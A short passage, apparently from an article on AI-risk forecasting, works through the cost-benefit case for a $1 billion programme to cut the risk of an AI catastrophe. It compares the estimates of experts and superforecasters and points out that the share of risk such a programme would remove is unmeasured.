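Suppose a $1 billion programme would remove 1% of the risk that AI kills a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. If each life is valued at only $1 million, the loss would be $800 trillion, so the programme would be worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe were above 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000. FRI's experts and superforecasters both put the chance above that for the years to 2030 alone, so they could support the programme without settling their disagreement.

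The weakest part of the calculation is $f$, the share of the risk that such a programme would remove, because nobody has measured it. If the programme removed only 0.01% of the risk, the chance of catastrophe would have to be above 1.25% to justify the spending. The experts' estimate of 2% by 2050 meets that threshold, but the superforecasters' 0.88% does not. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to estimate how the odds would change under different policies, a question most published surveys omit.
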